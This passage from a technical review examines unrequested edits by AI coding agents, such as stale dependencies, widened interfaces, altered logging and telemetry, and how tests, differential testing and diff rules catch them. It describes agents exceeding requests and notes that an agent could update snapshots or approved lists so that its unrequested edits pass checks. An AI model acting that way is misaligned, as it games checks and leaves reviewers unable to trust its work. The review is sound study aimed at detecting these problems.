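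Singla and colleagues also subtract the changes that introduced a flaw from the changes that fixed one. Agents made 826 changes that fixed a flaw and 924 that introduced one, for a net result of −98. Humans made 1,975 that fixed a flaw and 659 that introduced one, for a net result of +1,316. The percentages, 2.46% and 1.64%, are better evidence for judging the versions that agents choose, though the net results make agents look much worse. Of the 1,414-point difference between the net results, 1,149 points come from the larger number of fixes by humans and only 265 from the larger number of flaws introduced by agents. Upgrading a package to remove a flaw is often a task in itself, and Singla and colleagues don't know if the two groups had similar tasks.

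Singla and colleagues studied pull requests from agents of 2025 or earlier. In 2026, Sharma and colleagues tested newer agents on 60 feature requests that didn't mention any package. They call a dependency stale if its manifest entry doesn't resolve to the latest release. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 declared a stale dependency in 42 of 146 runs (29%), and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 54 of 139 (39%).

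GitHub Actions accounts for much of this. Its workflow files are also manifests, because they list reusable steps and their versions. They make up nearly all the CI/CD changes in Ghaleb's data. Both agents wrote the versions from memory, and used version 4 of the step that fetches a project's code when the latest was 7.0.1. All 60 GitHub Actions runs contained stale versions. Without those runs, the rates fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek.

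The agents declared far fewer stale versions when a tool looked up the version for them. Neither DeepSeek nor Opus declared one in any npm or PyPI run, mostly because they used package manager commands that fetch the latest release. In Maven, a Java ecosystem where agents often type versions directly, DeepSeek declared a stale version in 19 of 30 runs and Opus in 6 of 30. Opus looked up the registry's current data before writing the file in 24 of its runs, compared with 14 for DeepSeek.

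A stale version is sometimes deliberate. Both agents picked an old release of Kotlin, a programming language, for a project that had to run on Java 7. Some teams also wait a few days before adopting any new release. Sharma and colleagues built a gate that blocks stale entries, but this kind of gate can't distinguish a deliberate choice from a version the agent supplied from memory.

### DepDec-Bench

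Singla and colleagues propose a benchmark, DepDec-Bench, that would score choices about dependencies separately from test results. It has four families of tasks:

- In reuse-available tasks, the project already has a suitable package. The agent should use it and not add another or write the same function again.
- In justified-add tasks, the project lacks something the task requires, so a new package is appropriate if it is on an approved list.
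- In avoid-unnecessary tasks, a new package would work, but the project's own code or the language's standard library is enough.
- In policy-safe selection tasks, the agent has to change a version and should avoid releases that are banned or have known flaws.

The retry patch would lose points on an avoid-unnecessary task, because its retry loop works without the new library. In one of the proposed reuse-available tasks, the agent must fix the parsing of dates in a standard format without adding dependencies. A correct solution calls a date parser the project already has. A solution that adds a second parser might pass the same date tests but would fail the task.

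The benchmark would apply the agent's diff, install the dependencies, run the tests and score the choice of packages. The agent would earn credit for reusing a package only if the package appears in records of what the program loaded or ran, so listing it in the manifest would not be enough. Singla and colleagues also plan pairs of tasks that differ only in whether a suitable package is already present. An agent that always adds packages, or never does, would get one task in each pair wrong.

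Each task would come in two forms. In one, the prompt includes the project's rules on dependencies, so breaking them clearly goes against the request. In the other, the benchmark applies the same rules without showing them to the agent. The second form tests the agent's judgment, but a low score wouldn't show that the agent ignored the user, because a team might be happy with a package that the hidden rules forbid.

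Singla and colleagues published only the benchmark's design and a plan for building it, and no results for any agent seem to have appeared since.

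## Wider public interfaces and changed logging or telemetry

Two edits in the retry patch remain: the exported helper and the log line that prints full URLs. Both take effect in every test run, but no assertion checks them.

### Why old tests pass on a wider interface

A library's public interface consists of the functions, parameters and accepted values that it offers to other programs. Suppose the HTTP client's main function is called fetch, and takes an address and an optional timeout. An agent could widen the interface by:

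- exporting a helper that calculates the delay before a retry;
- adding an optional parameter to fetch that sets the number of retries;
- letting fetch accept a list of addresses as well as a single one.

Developers wrote the 40 pass-to-pass tests before any of these options existed. The tests call fetch with one address and a timeout, and those calls still work.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, describe this in terms of sets. Let *A* be the set of calls that the old interface accepts, and *A*′ the set that the new one accepts. The change is backward compatible if

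*A* ⊆ *A*′

which means that every old call is still valid. A test that makes a valid old call uses a member of *A*, so it can't reveal what else *A*′ contains.

Some tests make invalid calls on purpose. If one of the 40 tests checks that `fetch` raises an error when it receives a list, it fails once `fetch` accepts lists. But developers write such tests only for the mistakes they expect. A snapshot test, which compares the full list of public names with a stored copy, would catch the exported helper.

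Existing calls still work after a new parameter is added only if the parameter has a default value, as *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries* (2026) also notes. If the number of retries had no default, every existing call to fetch would lack a required argument, and the tests would fail at once.

### How an addition becomes a commitment

While the delay helper is internal, the client's maintainers can rename or delete it whenever they like. Suppose the agent exports it, the next release includes it, and another team uses it to schedule its own retries. If the maintainers later delete the helper, the other team's program crashes. To avoid this, the maintainers must either keep a function they never decided to offer or warn its users and give them time to switch.

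This matters most in libraries that many others build on. *pymatgen* (2026) describes a materials science library with thousands of users and hundreds of dependent packages, and calls backward compatibility in such libraries "a community contract".

*Understanding API Usage and Testing* (2025) found that 16 of 21 C libraries had exported functions that none of the studied client programs used. In HDF5, a library for storing scientific data, those programs left 61% of the functions unused. Deleting such a function may be harmless, but maintainers can't see the private programs that might call it.

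A wider interface can also cause problems as soon as it is released. Ameur and colleagues studied tools that follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets AI agents call outside programs. Each tool publishes a schema of the arguments it accepts. In version 0.1.35 of Desktop Commander, the tool for running commands gained a "shell" argument, which selects the program that interprets the command. All old calls still worked, but a user may have written a rule that allows only certain commands, and the same command text can do something different in another shell.

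### Breaking changes

A breaking change removes or alters something that existing callers use. *Update from Hell* (2026) gives an example from a Go client library for GitLab, where identifiers changed from int to int64 between versions 0.161.1 and 1.2.0. Go doesn't convert between these types automatically, so code that stores an identifier as an int stops compiling, and its tests can't run.

Tests catch a breaking change only if they use the part of the interface that changed and nobody updates them to match. If an agent renames `fetch` and updates every test that calls it, the suite passes, but outside programs that still call `fetch` crash.

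Widening is harder to distinguish from breaking when the change affects what a program returns. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* describes a new property, ipTags, that began to appear in responses from Microsoft's Azure networking services. The addition broke clients that couldn't parse an unknown field, even though nothing had been removed from the responses.

Ferdous and colleagues measured how often agents and humans make potentially breaking changes. They started with 7,191 agent and 1,402 human pull requests to Python projects in the AIDev collection, and kept those for new features, bug fixes, performance, refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and chores (routine upkeep). Their detector works on the change that one commit makes to one file:

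1. It rebuilds the code before and after each changed block.
2. It parses both versions into an abstract syntax tree (AST), which represents code as nested parts such as classes, functions and parameters.
3. It compares the trees against 17 patterns of removal, modification and addition that can break callers.

The detector flagged 805 of 23,333 file changes by agents (3.45%) and 2,733 of 36,991 by humans (7.40%).

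| Type of task | Agents' file changes flagged | Humans' file changes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores | 9.35% | 4.95% |
| All | 3.45% | 7.40% |

Ferdous and colleagues conclude that agents are safer than humans at building new things and riskier at maintenance. The paper groups performance work with building, but the performance figures go against that pattern.

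The overall gap partly reflects a small number of large human pull requests. At least one flagged change appeared in 11.3% of agents' pull requests and 21.18% of humans'. Among these, agents' pull requests averaged about 1.5 flagged file changes each, and humans' averaged about 13. Human pull requests also contained about seven times as many relevant file changes on average, which gave each one more chances to be flagged.

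Two of the researchers independently checked 94 randomly chosen flagged changes. One confirmed 90 (95.7%) and the other 88 (93.6%), with a Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of 0.79. The detector therefore has high precision, but its recall is unknown because they didn't check a sample of unflagged changes. The researchers also counted changes to functions that nobody outside the project uses, and they didn't compare the changes with the requests, some of which may have asked for an old function to be removed.

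### Studies that come close to counting widening

These figures leave out interface additions that look harmless, such as a new function or an optional parameter. Such additions break no existing calls, so a detector of breaking changes is not designed to flag them. No published study seems to count how often agents widen public interfaces, whether or not anyone asked them to. Tools that compare two versions of an interface could produce that count.

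Ameur and colleagues give the most direct count of widening, but they don't separate agents' changes from humans'. They compared successive versions of tools in 604 releases from 39 public servers and found 580 schema changes that kept every old call valid. Of these, 412 (71%) allowed at least one new value or field. Many were harmless, such as a new option for splitting results into pages. The researchers identified by hand at least 76 of the 580 changes (13%) that added or widened an argument that controls something important, such as where the tool sends data or which project it acts on.

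An automatic labeller that looked for suspicious argument names flagged 84 changes, 62 of which came from two packages. Ameur and colleagues therefore treat their results as proof that such changes exist, but not as an estimate of how common they are.

Agents also seem to widen the range of values that code accepts. In TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checks, a parameter marked "any" accepts every kind of value. Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle (2026), in *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, found that agents added "any" an average of 2.16 times per pull request, compared with 0.24 for humans. They studied only pull requests that involved types, 545 by agents and 269 by humans. The compiler removes types before the program runs, so loosening a type doesn't by itself change any test result. The count includes variables inside functions, which are not part of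 any interface. The difference was also small relative to the variation between pull requests, and one agent, GitHub Copilot, tended to remove "any" overall.

Studies of refactoring mix widening with other changes. In Java projects, *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) found that 52.4% of the operations in commits that agents labelled as refactoring changed only signatures, such as names, parameters and access rules, compared with 54.9% for humans in an earlier study. Of all the agents' refactoring operations, 36.6% were in commits whose messages didn't mention refactoring, which suggests that agents often restructure code in passing. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026) found that changes to access modifiers, the keywords that control which other code can use a method or attribute, made up about 4% to 11% of an agent's refactoring operations in Java, depending on the setup. That count includes changes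 that narrow access as well as changes that widen it.

Another approach is to look for additions that are absent from the developer's own fix. In *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two language models explain why some successful patches were longer than the developer's. The models labelled about 10% of these patches over-engineered, a category that covers unnecessary classes, functions and parameters. Some of those additions were probably internal rather than part of a public interface.

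Labelling rules can also exclude this kind of edit. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) doesn't count a new helper as an extra edit if the function the agent had to write calls it. That is reasonable for the helper's code, but the client doesn't need to export the helper for the retry loop to call it.

### What a changed log line can break

Programs write logs so that people can later find out what happened. A log entry usually has a message and a level that shows how serious the event is, and it may also have named fields that other programs can read. The HTTP client writes its logs separately from the response it returns, and its tests check only the response. Many test runners hide log output unless a test fails, so developers may not notice a change in the logs either. Tests can capture and check logs, but most have no reason to.

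Suppose the client logs each failed request, and an agent tidies up the entry while adding the retry:

| Part of the entry | Before | After | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | ERROR | WARNING | An alert that counts errors never goes off |
| Message | request failed | request unsuccessful | A saved search for the old text finds nothing |
| Field | status | status_code | A program that groups failures by status finds none |

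The new log entry may well be better written, and the client still returns the same responses. The failures occur in other systems, which often belong to other teams. They are also easy to misread, because a broken alert looks the same as one with no errors to report.

The log line in the retry patch causes a different problem by adding to log volume. If a program makes 500,000 requests a day and logs a 400-byte line for each, it writes an extra 200 megabytes a day. That hardly matters for one program, but a company that runs 1,000 copies would store an extra 200 gigabytes a day, and many log services charge by volume.

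The access tokens in the URLs are a more serious problem. Anyone who can read the logs can copy a token and use it until it expires. Companies often send logs to outside services and keep them for months, so deleting the logging line doesn't undo the leak. Someone also has to revoke the exposed tokens.

Comparisons of program behaviour can miss these changes too. Wang and colleagues had models look for functional differences between agents' and developers' patches, but told the models to ignore log statements, as well as message wording that the request didn't specify.

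### How agents change logging

*Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) compares 4,550 agent pull requests with 3,276 human ones from 81 popular repositories. It identifies log statements with regular expressions (regexes), which are patterns that match text. In Python, for example, they match a standard logger name followed by a level such as "info" or "error". In a manual check of 380 diffs, the regexes had 96% precision (few false matches) and 94% recall (few missed log statements). They can miss loggers with unusual names and are designed to ignore ordinary print statements.

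Agents changed logging in 941 of their pull requests (20.7%) and humans in 766 of theirs (23.4%). Ouatiti and colleagues excluded four repositories with no logging changes and found that agents changed logging less often than humans in 45 of the remaining 77 (58.4%).

In the 67 repositories where both groups changed logging, agents typically changed about 30% more log statements per 1,000 changed lines. This is mostly because agents' pull requests were smaller, and small pull requests tend to have more log statements per line. Among pull requests with more than 2,500 changed lines, the medians were almost equal, at 1.64 and 1.59 log statements per 1,000 lines. The 30% figure is therefore weak evidence that agents add too much logging.

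Debug prints and scratch scripts almost never remained in the successful patches that Goel and colleagues examined, so the log statements left in those patches are more likely to be ones the agent meant to keep.

Developers rarely ask for logging in writing. Ouatiti and colleagues could see a linked issue or a repository instruction file for 1,308 of the agents' pull requests, and only 61 of these (4.7%) came with a logging instruction. Of the 941 agent pull requests that changed logging, 932 had no visible logging instruction. Some of those 932 changes may still have been requested, since users may have asked for logging in a private chat, and a request for a new feature may reasonably include logging its errors.

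When developers did ask for logging changes, agents often failed to make them. Ouatiti and colleagues report that agents didn't comply with 67% of requests to add or improve logging. That figure appears to come from only 15 pull requests with instructions in linked issues. Agents didn't comply in 10 of them, and two of the 15 asked for logs to be removed. Agents complied even less often with instructions in repository files to add logging (3 of 36), but a general rule such as "log all errors" may not apply to every change, and some agents may never have loaded the file. The agents used models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are far behind current ones, so compliance may have improved since.

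Humans made 72.5% of the later edits to logging in agents' pull requests and 99.5% of those in human pull requests. Ouatiti and colleagues call the human edits to agents' logging repairs and describe the people who make them as "silent janitors", because they usually fix the logs without leaving a review comment. Among pull requests that introduced logging changes, 77.2% of agents' and 81.6% of humans' had their logging revised in a later commit, so the figures don't show that agents' logs need more revision.

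Review comments offer little protection. Only 2.18% of agents' pull requests and 2.17% of humans' received any comment about logging, and bots wrote most of those comments. A reviewer who noticed the full URLs in the retry patch might delete the line without commenting, and these figures would not include that fix.

### Telemetry

Telemetry is usage data that a program sends to another machine, often one run by the program's developer or an analytics company, whereas ordinary logs may stay on the machine that wrote them. If the agent added a call that reported every retry and the failed server's address to an analytics service, the client would send out a list of servers its users contact, possibly including private ones inside their company.

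The 41 tests could easily pass. Test environments often turn telemetry off, block network access or replace the sender with a fake one. Telemetry code also tends to ignore its own errors so that a failed report doesn't crash the program. If the report can't be sent, the client still returns the response the test checks for.

The effects of added telemetry depend on who uses the program. On a machine with restricted network access, each attempt to send a report might take several seconds to fail. A company may have promised its customers that it collects no such data, or may need their consent first. If a change removes or renames an existing report, the team that uses the data may think that people have stopped using a feature.

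No study seems to have measured how often agents add, change or remove telemetry, so there is no rate to compare with the one for logging. Ouatiti and colleagues used regexes that match standard logging calls and would usually miss calls to an analytics service. Goel and colleagues' categories don't separate telemetry from other code.

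## The view that better tests can close the gap

The 41 tests miss six edits in the retry patch, but a developer could write a test that would catch each one. The main argument for better tests is that developers could write them for nearly all unrequested edits, most of which are now untested. Once a test exists, it also runs on every later diff with almost no extra effort, and it works the same way whether an agent or a human made the change.

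| Edit in the retry patch | A test that would fail |
|---|---|
| Exported helper | Compare the client's public names with a stored list |
| Shorter default timeout | Compare each public function's default values with a stored list |
| Full URLs in the log | Send a request with a made-up token and check that no log entry contains it |
| Unused retry library | Check that the project imports every package in its manifest |
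| Rewritten proxy branch | Connect through a fake proxy and check for the old result |
| Notes file | Compare the project's files with a stored list |

### Snapshots, captured logs and coverage rules

A snapshot test for the HTTP client can store a line for each public name, with its parameters and default values. After the retry patch, the line for the main function changes from `fetch(url, timeout=30)` to `fetch(url, timeout=10)`, and the helper adds a line. One short test catches two of the six edits. But if the client reads its default timeout from a settings file, the function's parameter list contains no number, so the snapshot misses the change to the timeout.

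A test has to capture log entries to catch the log line, and pytest can collect them in a list. The test fetches an address that contains a made-up token, then asserts that the token appears in none of the entries. Developers can reword their log messages without breaking the test. It should switch on the most detailed logging level, because Python by default discards minor entries, which might contain the token. The test would still pass if an agent changed an entry from ERROR to WARNING, so catching that change requires a separate assertion.

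The manifest test fails on the unused retry library, but it also fails on packages that a project uses without importing, such as command-line tools, so developers have to list exceptions. Neither this test nor the one for the notes file runs the client, so both could just as well be rules for checking the diff.

Ordinary tests don't check much of this tidiness. *SWE Atlas* includes tasks in which agents restructure code without changing what it does. Every model would have passed 60% to 80% of these tasks on tests alone. Pass rates on the written criteria were about 15 to 40 points lower, partly because agents left old definitions and unused imports in place.

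To catch the proxy branch, a project can require its tests to run a minimum share of the changed lines, say 90%. The retry patch has 60% patch coverage, so the project would block it until the agent tests the branch or removes it. But an agent can also meet the requirement with a test that runs the branch and asserts nothing.

Even a test with good assertions may only record what the new code does. Goel and colleagues looked at 5,439 successful patches in which agents had edited tests. In 52.0% of them, the agent wrote all the tests after its last needed code edit, and a test failed before the fix and passed afterwards in only 8.7%. If the rewritten proxy branch drops a header that the old one sent, a test based on the new code is unlikely to check for it.

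### Testing the configuration that will be deployed

Some tests miss a changed default because they run with their own settings. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures*, converted existing tests into "ctests", which use the settings that a company is about to deploy. The conversion has four steps:

1. Change the code that loads settings, so that tests receive the values for deployment.
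2. Run each test and log which settings it reads and which it sets itself.
3. If a test sets a value itself, don't use that test to check that setting.
4. Try other valid values for the remaining settings, such as half and double a number. If the test fails on one of these, it relied on the old value, so don't use it to check that setting either.

This produced 7,974 ctests for five systems, including HBase. The researchers then reproduced 64 real failures that had followed a configuration change, and the ctests detected 62 of them (96.9%). In 13 of the 64 cases the new setting was valid but exposed a bug in the code, which a check of the value alone would miss. All 64 changes had caused failures, so the result doesn't show how often ctests fail on harmless changes.

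Step 3 rules out the most relevant test for the retry patch, the one with the silent server, because it sets its own timeout of 0.1 seconds and so can't check the default. Ctests would help more in the version with settings files, where they would replace the test value of 2 seconds with the new production value of 10. Even then every test would pass, because no fake server takes between 10 and 30 seconds to answer. Someone would still have to write a test with a slow server, or one that reads the value directly.

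Developers can also rewrite tests that set their own values. Sun and colleagues tried this on 263 tests that set at least one of 44 environment settings, such as ports and file paths. They either deleted the line that set the value or changed the assertion to use the deployment value. This worked for 102 tests (38.8%), and in four of the five systems it took only two or three lines per test. The other 161 tests needed larger changes or would not have benefited.

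A talk at SPLASH (2023), a programming conference, describes Google's "configuration diffing", which compares the output of the code that generates settings before and after a change, without anyone having to write a test. For the HTTP client, the comparison would show the production timeout going from 30 to 10, even though the agent never edited the production file. According to the talk's summary, the method does not prevent every outage.

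### Differential testing

A snapshot covers only what its author chose to store. A differential test runs two versions of a program on the same input and compares the results, so nobody has to write down the expected answer. Finding an input on which the versions differ is difficult, and recent tools use language models to look for one.

Wang, Pradel and Liu built one such tool, PatchDiff, for *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*. It compares an agent's patch with the developer's patch for the same issue:

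1. PatchDiff runs the project's tests under each patch and records the chain of calls from each test to any function that a patch modified.
2. In each chain, it picks the first function outside the test files. Developers already test this function directly, so they probably have expectations about what it does. PatchDiff keeps at most ten of these target functions, preferring those with the shortest path to the modified code.
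3. For each target, it gives a language model both patches, the relevant code and an example of a call chain. The model has to write tests that pass under one patch and fail under the other. It gets up to two rounds to repair tests that fail under both.
4. PatchDiff runs each remaining test 20 times under each patch. It keeps a test only if it passes all 20 runs under one patch and fails at least once under the other.

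If the proxy code is in a function that the existing tests call, PatchDiff can start from those calls. But if it is in a separate function that no test reaches, there is no call chain and PatchDiff has no target.

PatchDiff found a behavioural difference in 260 of 877 patches that had passed the benchmark (29.6%). Running all of the developers' own tests would have missed 215 of these. In a subset of 133 patches, PatchDiff found differences in 56, while two general-purpose test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, found none. This comparison is weak because technical problems left Pynguin with tests for only three patches and CoverUp with tests for 40.

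The researchers examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand. In 21 (27.3%), the difference came from behaviour that the agent had changed and the developer had left alone. In only four had the developer changed something that the agent had not. If the sample is representative, about 8% of all passing patches contained an extra change in behaviour that PatchDiff could expose. The three agents in the study are much older than current ones, so this rate may be out of date.

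One of those extra changes was clearly a mistake. A patch for Django fixed the reported bug but also repeated a line that adds an entry to a list, so the list contained duplicates. Of the 77 patches, 22 (28.6%) were wrong, eight of them because of a faulty extra change, and four were correct. The researchers could not judge the other 51 (66.2%) because the issue didn't specify the behaviour in question. Better test generation would not have helped with those, since PatchDiff had already found the difference.

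Outside a benchmark there is usually no developer's patch to compare with. DiffTestGen, the tool by Hu and colleagues, compares the program before and after a change instead:

1. DiffTestGen lists the functions that the diff changed. For an internal function, it searches backwards through the function's callers until it reaches ones that outside programs can use, and keeps up to five of these entry points.
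2. It gives a language model the diff and instructions for reaching the changed code, and the model writes about 20 tests.
3. It returns broken tests to the model for repair, along with tests that call internal functions directly.
4. It measures how many of the changed lines ran, marks the ones that did not, and asks for more tests. It stops when every changed line has run or a round brings no improvement.

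Step 4 uses a measure called union coverage, which counts changed lines in both versions:

union coverage = (changed lines run in the old version + changed lines run in the new version) ÷ (all changed lines in the old version + all changed lines in the new version)

The old version matters when code is deleted. If an agent only removes a safety check, the new version has no changed lines for patch coverage to count, but union coverage still counts the deleted lines.

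Hu and colleagues tried DiffTestGen on 463 pull requests to four Python projects. It found a behavioural difference in 78.2% of them, with an average union coverage of 90.7%. On the 439 pull requests used to compare tools, DiffTestGen found differences in 350 and Testora in 251. When Testora started with 100 tests per pull request instead of 20, it found differences in 277. The instructions for reaching the code helped most, since adding only these instructions to Testora raised its count to 330. DiffTestGen cost about four cents and took 16 minutes per pull request.

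Most of these differences were intended, because people usually submit a pull request to change what a program does. Hu and colleagues examined 70 pull requests in which only DiffTestGen had found a difference. A language model compared a sample of the differences with the pull request descriptions and flagged seven pull requests as possible regressions, changes that break something that used to work. Five of the seven were real regressions. The 78.2% figure therefore measures how well the tool finds changes in behaviour, and the share of unrequested changes could be far lower.

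DiffTestGen could expose several edits in the retry patch. The new timeout appears in the diff, so the model might write a test in which the server waits 15 seconds. It might also write a test that connects through a proxy, or one that imports the helper by its public name, which would cause an error in the old version. The log line could go undetected, because DiffTestGen compares only outputs and errors. No generated input could expose the notes file or the unused library. The tool would also report the retry loop, because the old version doesn't retry.

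### An experiment with planted bugs

Mutation testing can find gaps in a test suite before an agent edits anything. If a tool changes the client's default timeout from 30 to 31 and every test passes, the maintainers know that no test checks the default.

Goel and colleagues used the method to measure how well different tests catch bugs in code that agents write. They planted 1,962 bugs in agents' patches for 271 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with 1,725 in needed code and 237 in unneeded code.

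| Tests | Bugs caught in needed code | Bugs caught in unneeded code | All bugs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tests in the files that agents edited | Not reported | Not reported | 45.6% |
| Tests that agents added | 73.2% | 31.2% | 68.1% |
| Task tests | 83.4% | 31.2% | 77.1% |

The gap between 83.4% and 31.2% is partly a result of how unneeded code is defined. Code counts as unneeded only if the task tests pass without it, so those tests are bound to check it less. The definition doesn't depend on the agents' own tests, so their drop from 73.2% to 31.2% is better evidence that unneeded code gets less testing.

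Tests can catch bugs even in code they would pass without, such as a check altered to reject valid input. A test suite that catches 31.2% of the bugs in unneeded code therefore doesn't necessarily catch 31.2% of unneeded edits.

The results support adding tests. Agents' new or strengthened tests caught 102 bugs that the task tests missed, which would raise the total caught from 77.1% to about 82%. These additional catches made up 9.3% of the bugs in unneeded code and 4.6% of those in needed code.

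However, these tests can also make an extra edit harder to remove. In 1,341 patches that edited tests and contained unneeded code, 37.8% of the blocks of test changes referred to names specific to the unneeded code. If a maintainer later deletes that code, some of those tests will probably fail, making it look as if the project needed the code.

The detection rate also varied by type of bug. The task tests caught 88.5% of the bugs that altered a condition but only 66.3% of those that altered a constant, the lowest rate of any type. The shorter timeout in the retry patch is a changed constant.

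### The frame problem

Every test in the opening table exists because someone thought of a specific thing that should stay the same. Requests rarely list such things. *On the Frame Problem in Procedure Specifications* (Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, 1995) analyses this gap in formal specifications, which state what must be true before and after a procedure runs. The frame problem, a term from artificial intelligence research, is the difficulty of stating that a procedure changes only what it has to.

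Their paper concerns procedures that change data, but an agent's edits to a program raise the same problem. Written in this style, the retry request requires the client to send the request again if the server's first answer is 503, and to return the second answer. A client that does this and also gives up after 10 seconds meets the specification. To rule out such additions, the specification would also have to require that the timeout, public names, log entries and everything else stay the same. With 100 kinds of request and 1,000 properties of the program, that could take nearly 100,000 statements.

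A general rule that nothing else may change is too strict. The retry loop sends extra traffic and slows some calls, and the user would expect both.

Borgida and colleagues adapt a solution from artificial intelligence, the explanation closure axiom. For each property, it lists the only things that can explain a change:

if the default timeout changed, then the request called for a new default timeout

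This takes one statement per property, so 1,000 statements would cover all 100 kinds of request, but the writer still has to think of the properties.

A snapshot test enforces only part of such a rule. It detects that the timeout changed, but it has no access to the request and can't check the explanation. The test therefore fails whether or not the user asked for a 10-second timeout. If the user did ask, the agent has to update the snapshot to finish the job. Many snapshot tools do this with a single command, and an agent trying to make all tests pass can run the same command when the user didn't ask. It can also add the retry library to a list of approved packages. The suite then passes again, and the unrequested edit is now part of the expected result.

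Supporters of better tests reply that the failed snapshot test still forced a decision and left a record of it. The new timeout now also appears in a short file that lists only the public interface, where a reviewer is more likely to spot it than as one changed line elsewhere in the diff.

That reply is convincing for things that few requests need to change, such as default values. It is much weaker for a list of all the project's files, because so many requests need a new file that reviewers would soon approve updates to the list without reading them. Better tests also take effort to write, and the developers Vera-Pérez and colleagues consulted thought most pseudo-tested methods weren't worth it.

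A project can also require a maintainer to approve every change to a snapshot file, so that an agent can't accept its own edit. The maintainer then has to read the request to find out whether the user wanted a 10-second timeout.

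## The view that fixed rules should check the diff

All 41 tests pass on the retry patch, but all six extra edits are visible in the diff. This is the main argument for static diff analysis, which applies fixed rules to the changed text or code structure without running the program. The diff records every changed line in the repository, including lines in files that no program opens. A rule also gives the same result each time and takes very little compute. For example, a rule that lists changed default values reports the new timeout even if nobody thought to test a server that takes 15 seconds to answer.

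Such rules can also be accurate. The detectors of log statements and breaking changes described earlier were correct in about 94% to 96% of the cases they flagged.

### Five ways to compare two versions

Suppose the HTTP client is a Python package and the retry patch touches five files: a new `notes.md`, the manifest, the lockfile, `client.py`, and `__init__.py`, which lists the public names. Each method in the table requires more knowledge of the code than the one above it.

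| Method | Input | Steps | Output on the retry patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| File and path rules | Names of the changed files | Compare each name with a list of allowed patterns | `notes.md` is new, and the manifest, lockfile and `__init__.py` have changed |
| Manifest and lockfile comparison | Both files, before and after | Turn each into a list of packages and versions, then subtract | One new package in the manifest, four in the lockfile |
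| Syntax-tree comparison | Each source file, before and after | Parse both versions, pair up the matching parts and list the rest | A constant went from 30 to 10; the retry loop and a log call are new; the proxy branch is different |
| Public interface comparison | The whole package, before and after | List the public names, parameters and defaults, then compare | One new public function; `fetch` has a new default timeout |
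| Impact analysis | The changed functions and a map of which functions call which | Follow the calls back from each changed function to the public ones | `fetch` can reach the retry loop, the log call and the proxy branch |

Path rules can take their input from `git diff --name-status`, a command in Git, the version control system that most projects use. It lists each changed file with a letter, such as A for added or M for modified. A rule that allows new files only in the source and test folders would flag `notes.md`. Path rules also work as a quick first filter. Ferdous and colleagues used one to drop tests, examples and other side files before searching for breaking changes, which left 60,324 of 168,511 file changes for closer analysis. But no path rule can separate the retry loop, which belongs in `client.py`, from the timeout, the log call and the proxy branch in the same file.

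Comparing manifests as lists of packages avoids some mistakes of plain text matching. If an agent sorts the manifest alphabetically, the diff shows many lines removed and added, but the two lists are identical. Comparing lockfiles also shows the three transitive dependencies and any existing package whose version changed to suit the retry library. Another rule can search the code for imports of the new package, and it finds none in the retry patch.

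A syntax tree leaves out layout details. Python's built-in `ast` module, for example, discards comments and blank lines. If an agent reformats a whole file, the text diff may cover every line while the trees from before and after the change are the same. A rule that compares trees can refer to parts of the code, as in "list every changed default value".

More elaborate tools detect whole operations. RefactoringMiner, which *Agentic Refactoring* used on Java projects, compares the syntax trees of successive versions and identifies 103 kinds of refactoring, with an F-score (a combination of precision and recall) of 99.5%. If an agent renames an internal function throughout the client, such a tool can report the rename as one operation for a reviewer to accept or reject, whereas reverting one block at a time makes every renamed line look necessary.

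Comparing public interfaces finds the same two edits as the snapshot test in the last section. It uses the old version of the package as the reference instead of a stored list, so an agent can't make the difference disappear by updating a snapshot. The comparison works best on complete versions. In the fragments that Ferdous and colleagues rebuilt from diffs, it can be hard to tell whether a function is public or is nested inside another function, where outside programs can't call it.

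Impact analysis shows which parts of a program an edit can affect. If a new log call runs on every request, for example, a reviewer might check it before an edit to a rarely used function. However, the analysis may miss some calls because some programs choose which function to call only while running.

Together, the five methods report all six extra edits. They also report the requested retry loop, so someone still has to separate it from the extra edits.

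### Tangled changes

Grouping the edits by purpose would make that sorting easier. A tangled change is one that serves several purposes, such as a bug fix combined with a cleanup. In *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes*, Herzig and Zeller (2013) manually checked more than 7,000 changes to five Java projects for tangling. They couldn't classify most of the changes, but judged between 7% and 20% of bug fixes to be tangled. About three quarters of the tangled changes combined just two tasks.

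In *A fine-grained data set and analysis of tangling in bug fixing commits*, four people labelled each line of bug fixes written by people. The study estimates that only 17% to 32% of all changes in these commits fixed the bug, though the share was 66% to 87% for changes to production code. The labellers actively disagreed on about 11% of lines, so even people who read the code closely can't always tell what an edit is for.

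Agents tangle their changes too, although the best-known figure has been revised down. Ferdous and colleagues quote an earlier version of *Agentic Refactoring* as finding that over 53% of agents' refactoring was in commits made for other purposes. The current version gives 36.6%, or 18,801 of 51,412 operations. The true share may be higher, because the paper counts a commit as deliberate refactoring if it contains any refactoring and its message matches one of 87 patterns, which include "Add\*" and "Fix\*". Read literally, those patterns match a message like "Add retry on 503", so if the agent also renamed a variable in that commit, the rename would count as deliberate.

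None of this shows that agents are worse than people. *Refactoring Runaway* (2026) compared how the two resolve issues and found that human developers refactored more often.

Herzig and Zeller also built one of the first algorithms for separating tangled changes:

1. Split the diff into operations, each of which adds or deletes a function definition or a function call.
2. Score each pair of operations from 0 to 1 for how likely they are to belong together. The score depends on how close they are in the file or folder structure, how closely calls connect them, how often their files changed together in the past, and whether they use the same variable.
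3. Start with each operation in its own group, and merge the two groups with the highest score. The score for two groups is the highest score of any pair of operations across them.
4. Repeat until the expected number of groups is left, or until no score exceeds a set threshold.

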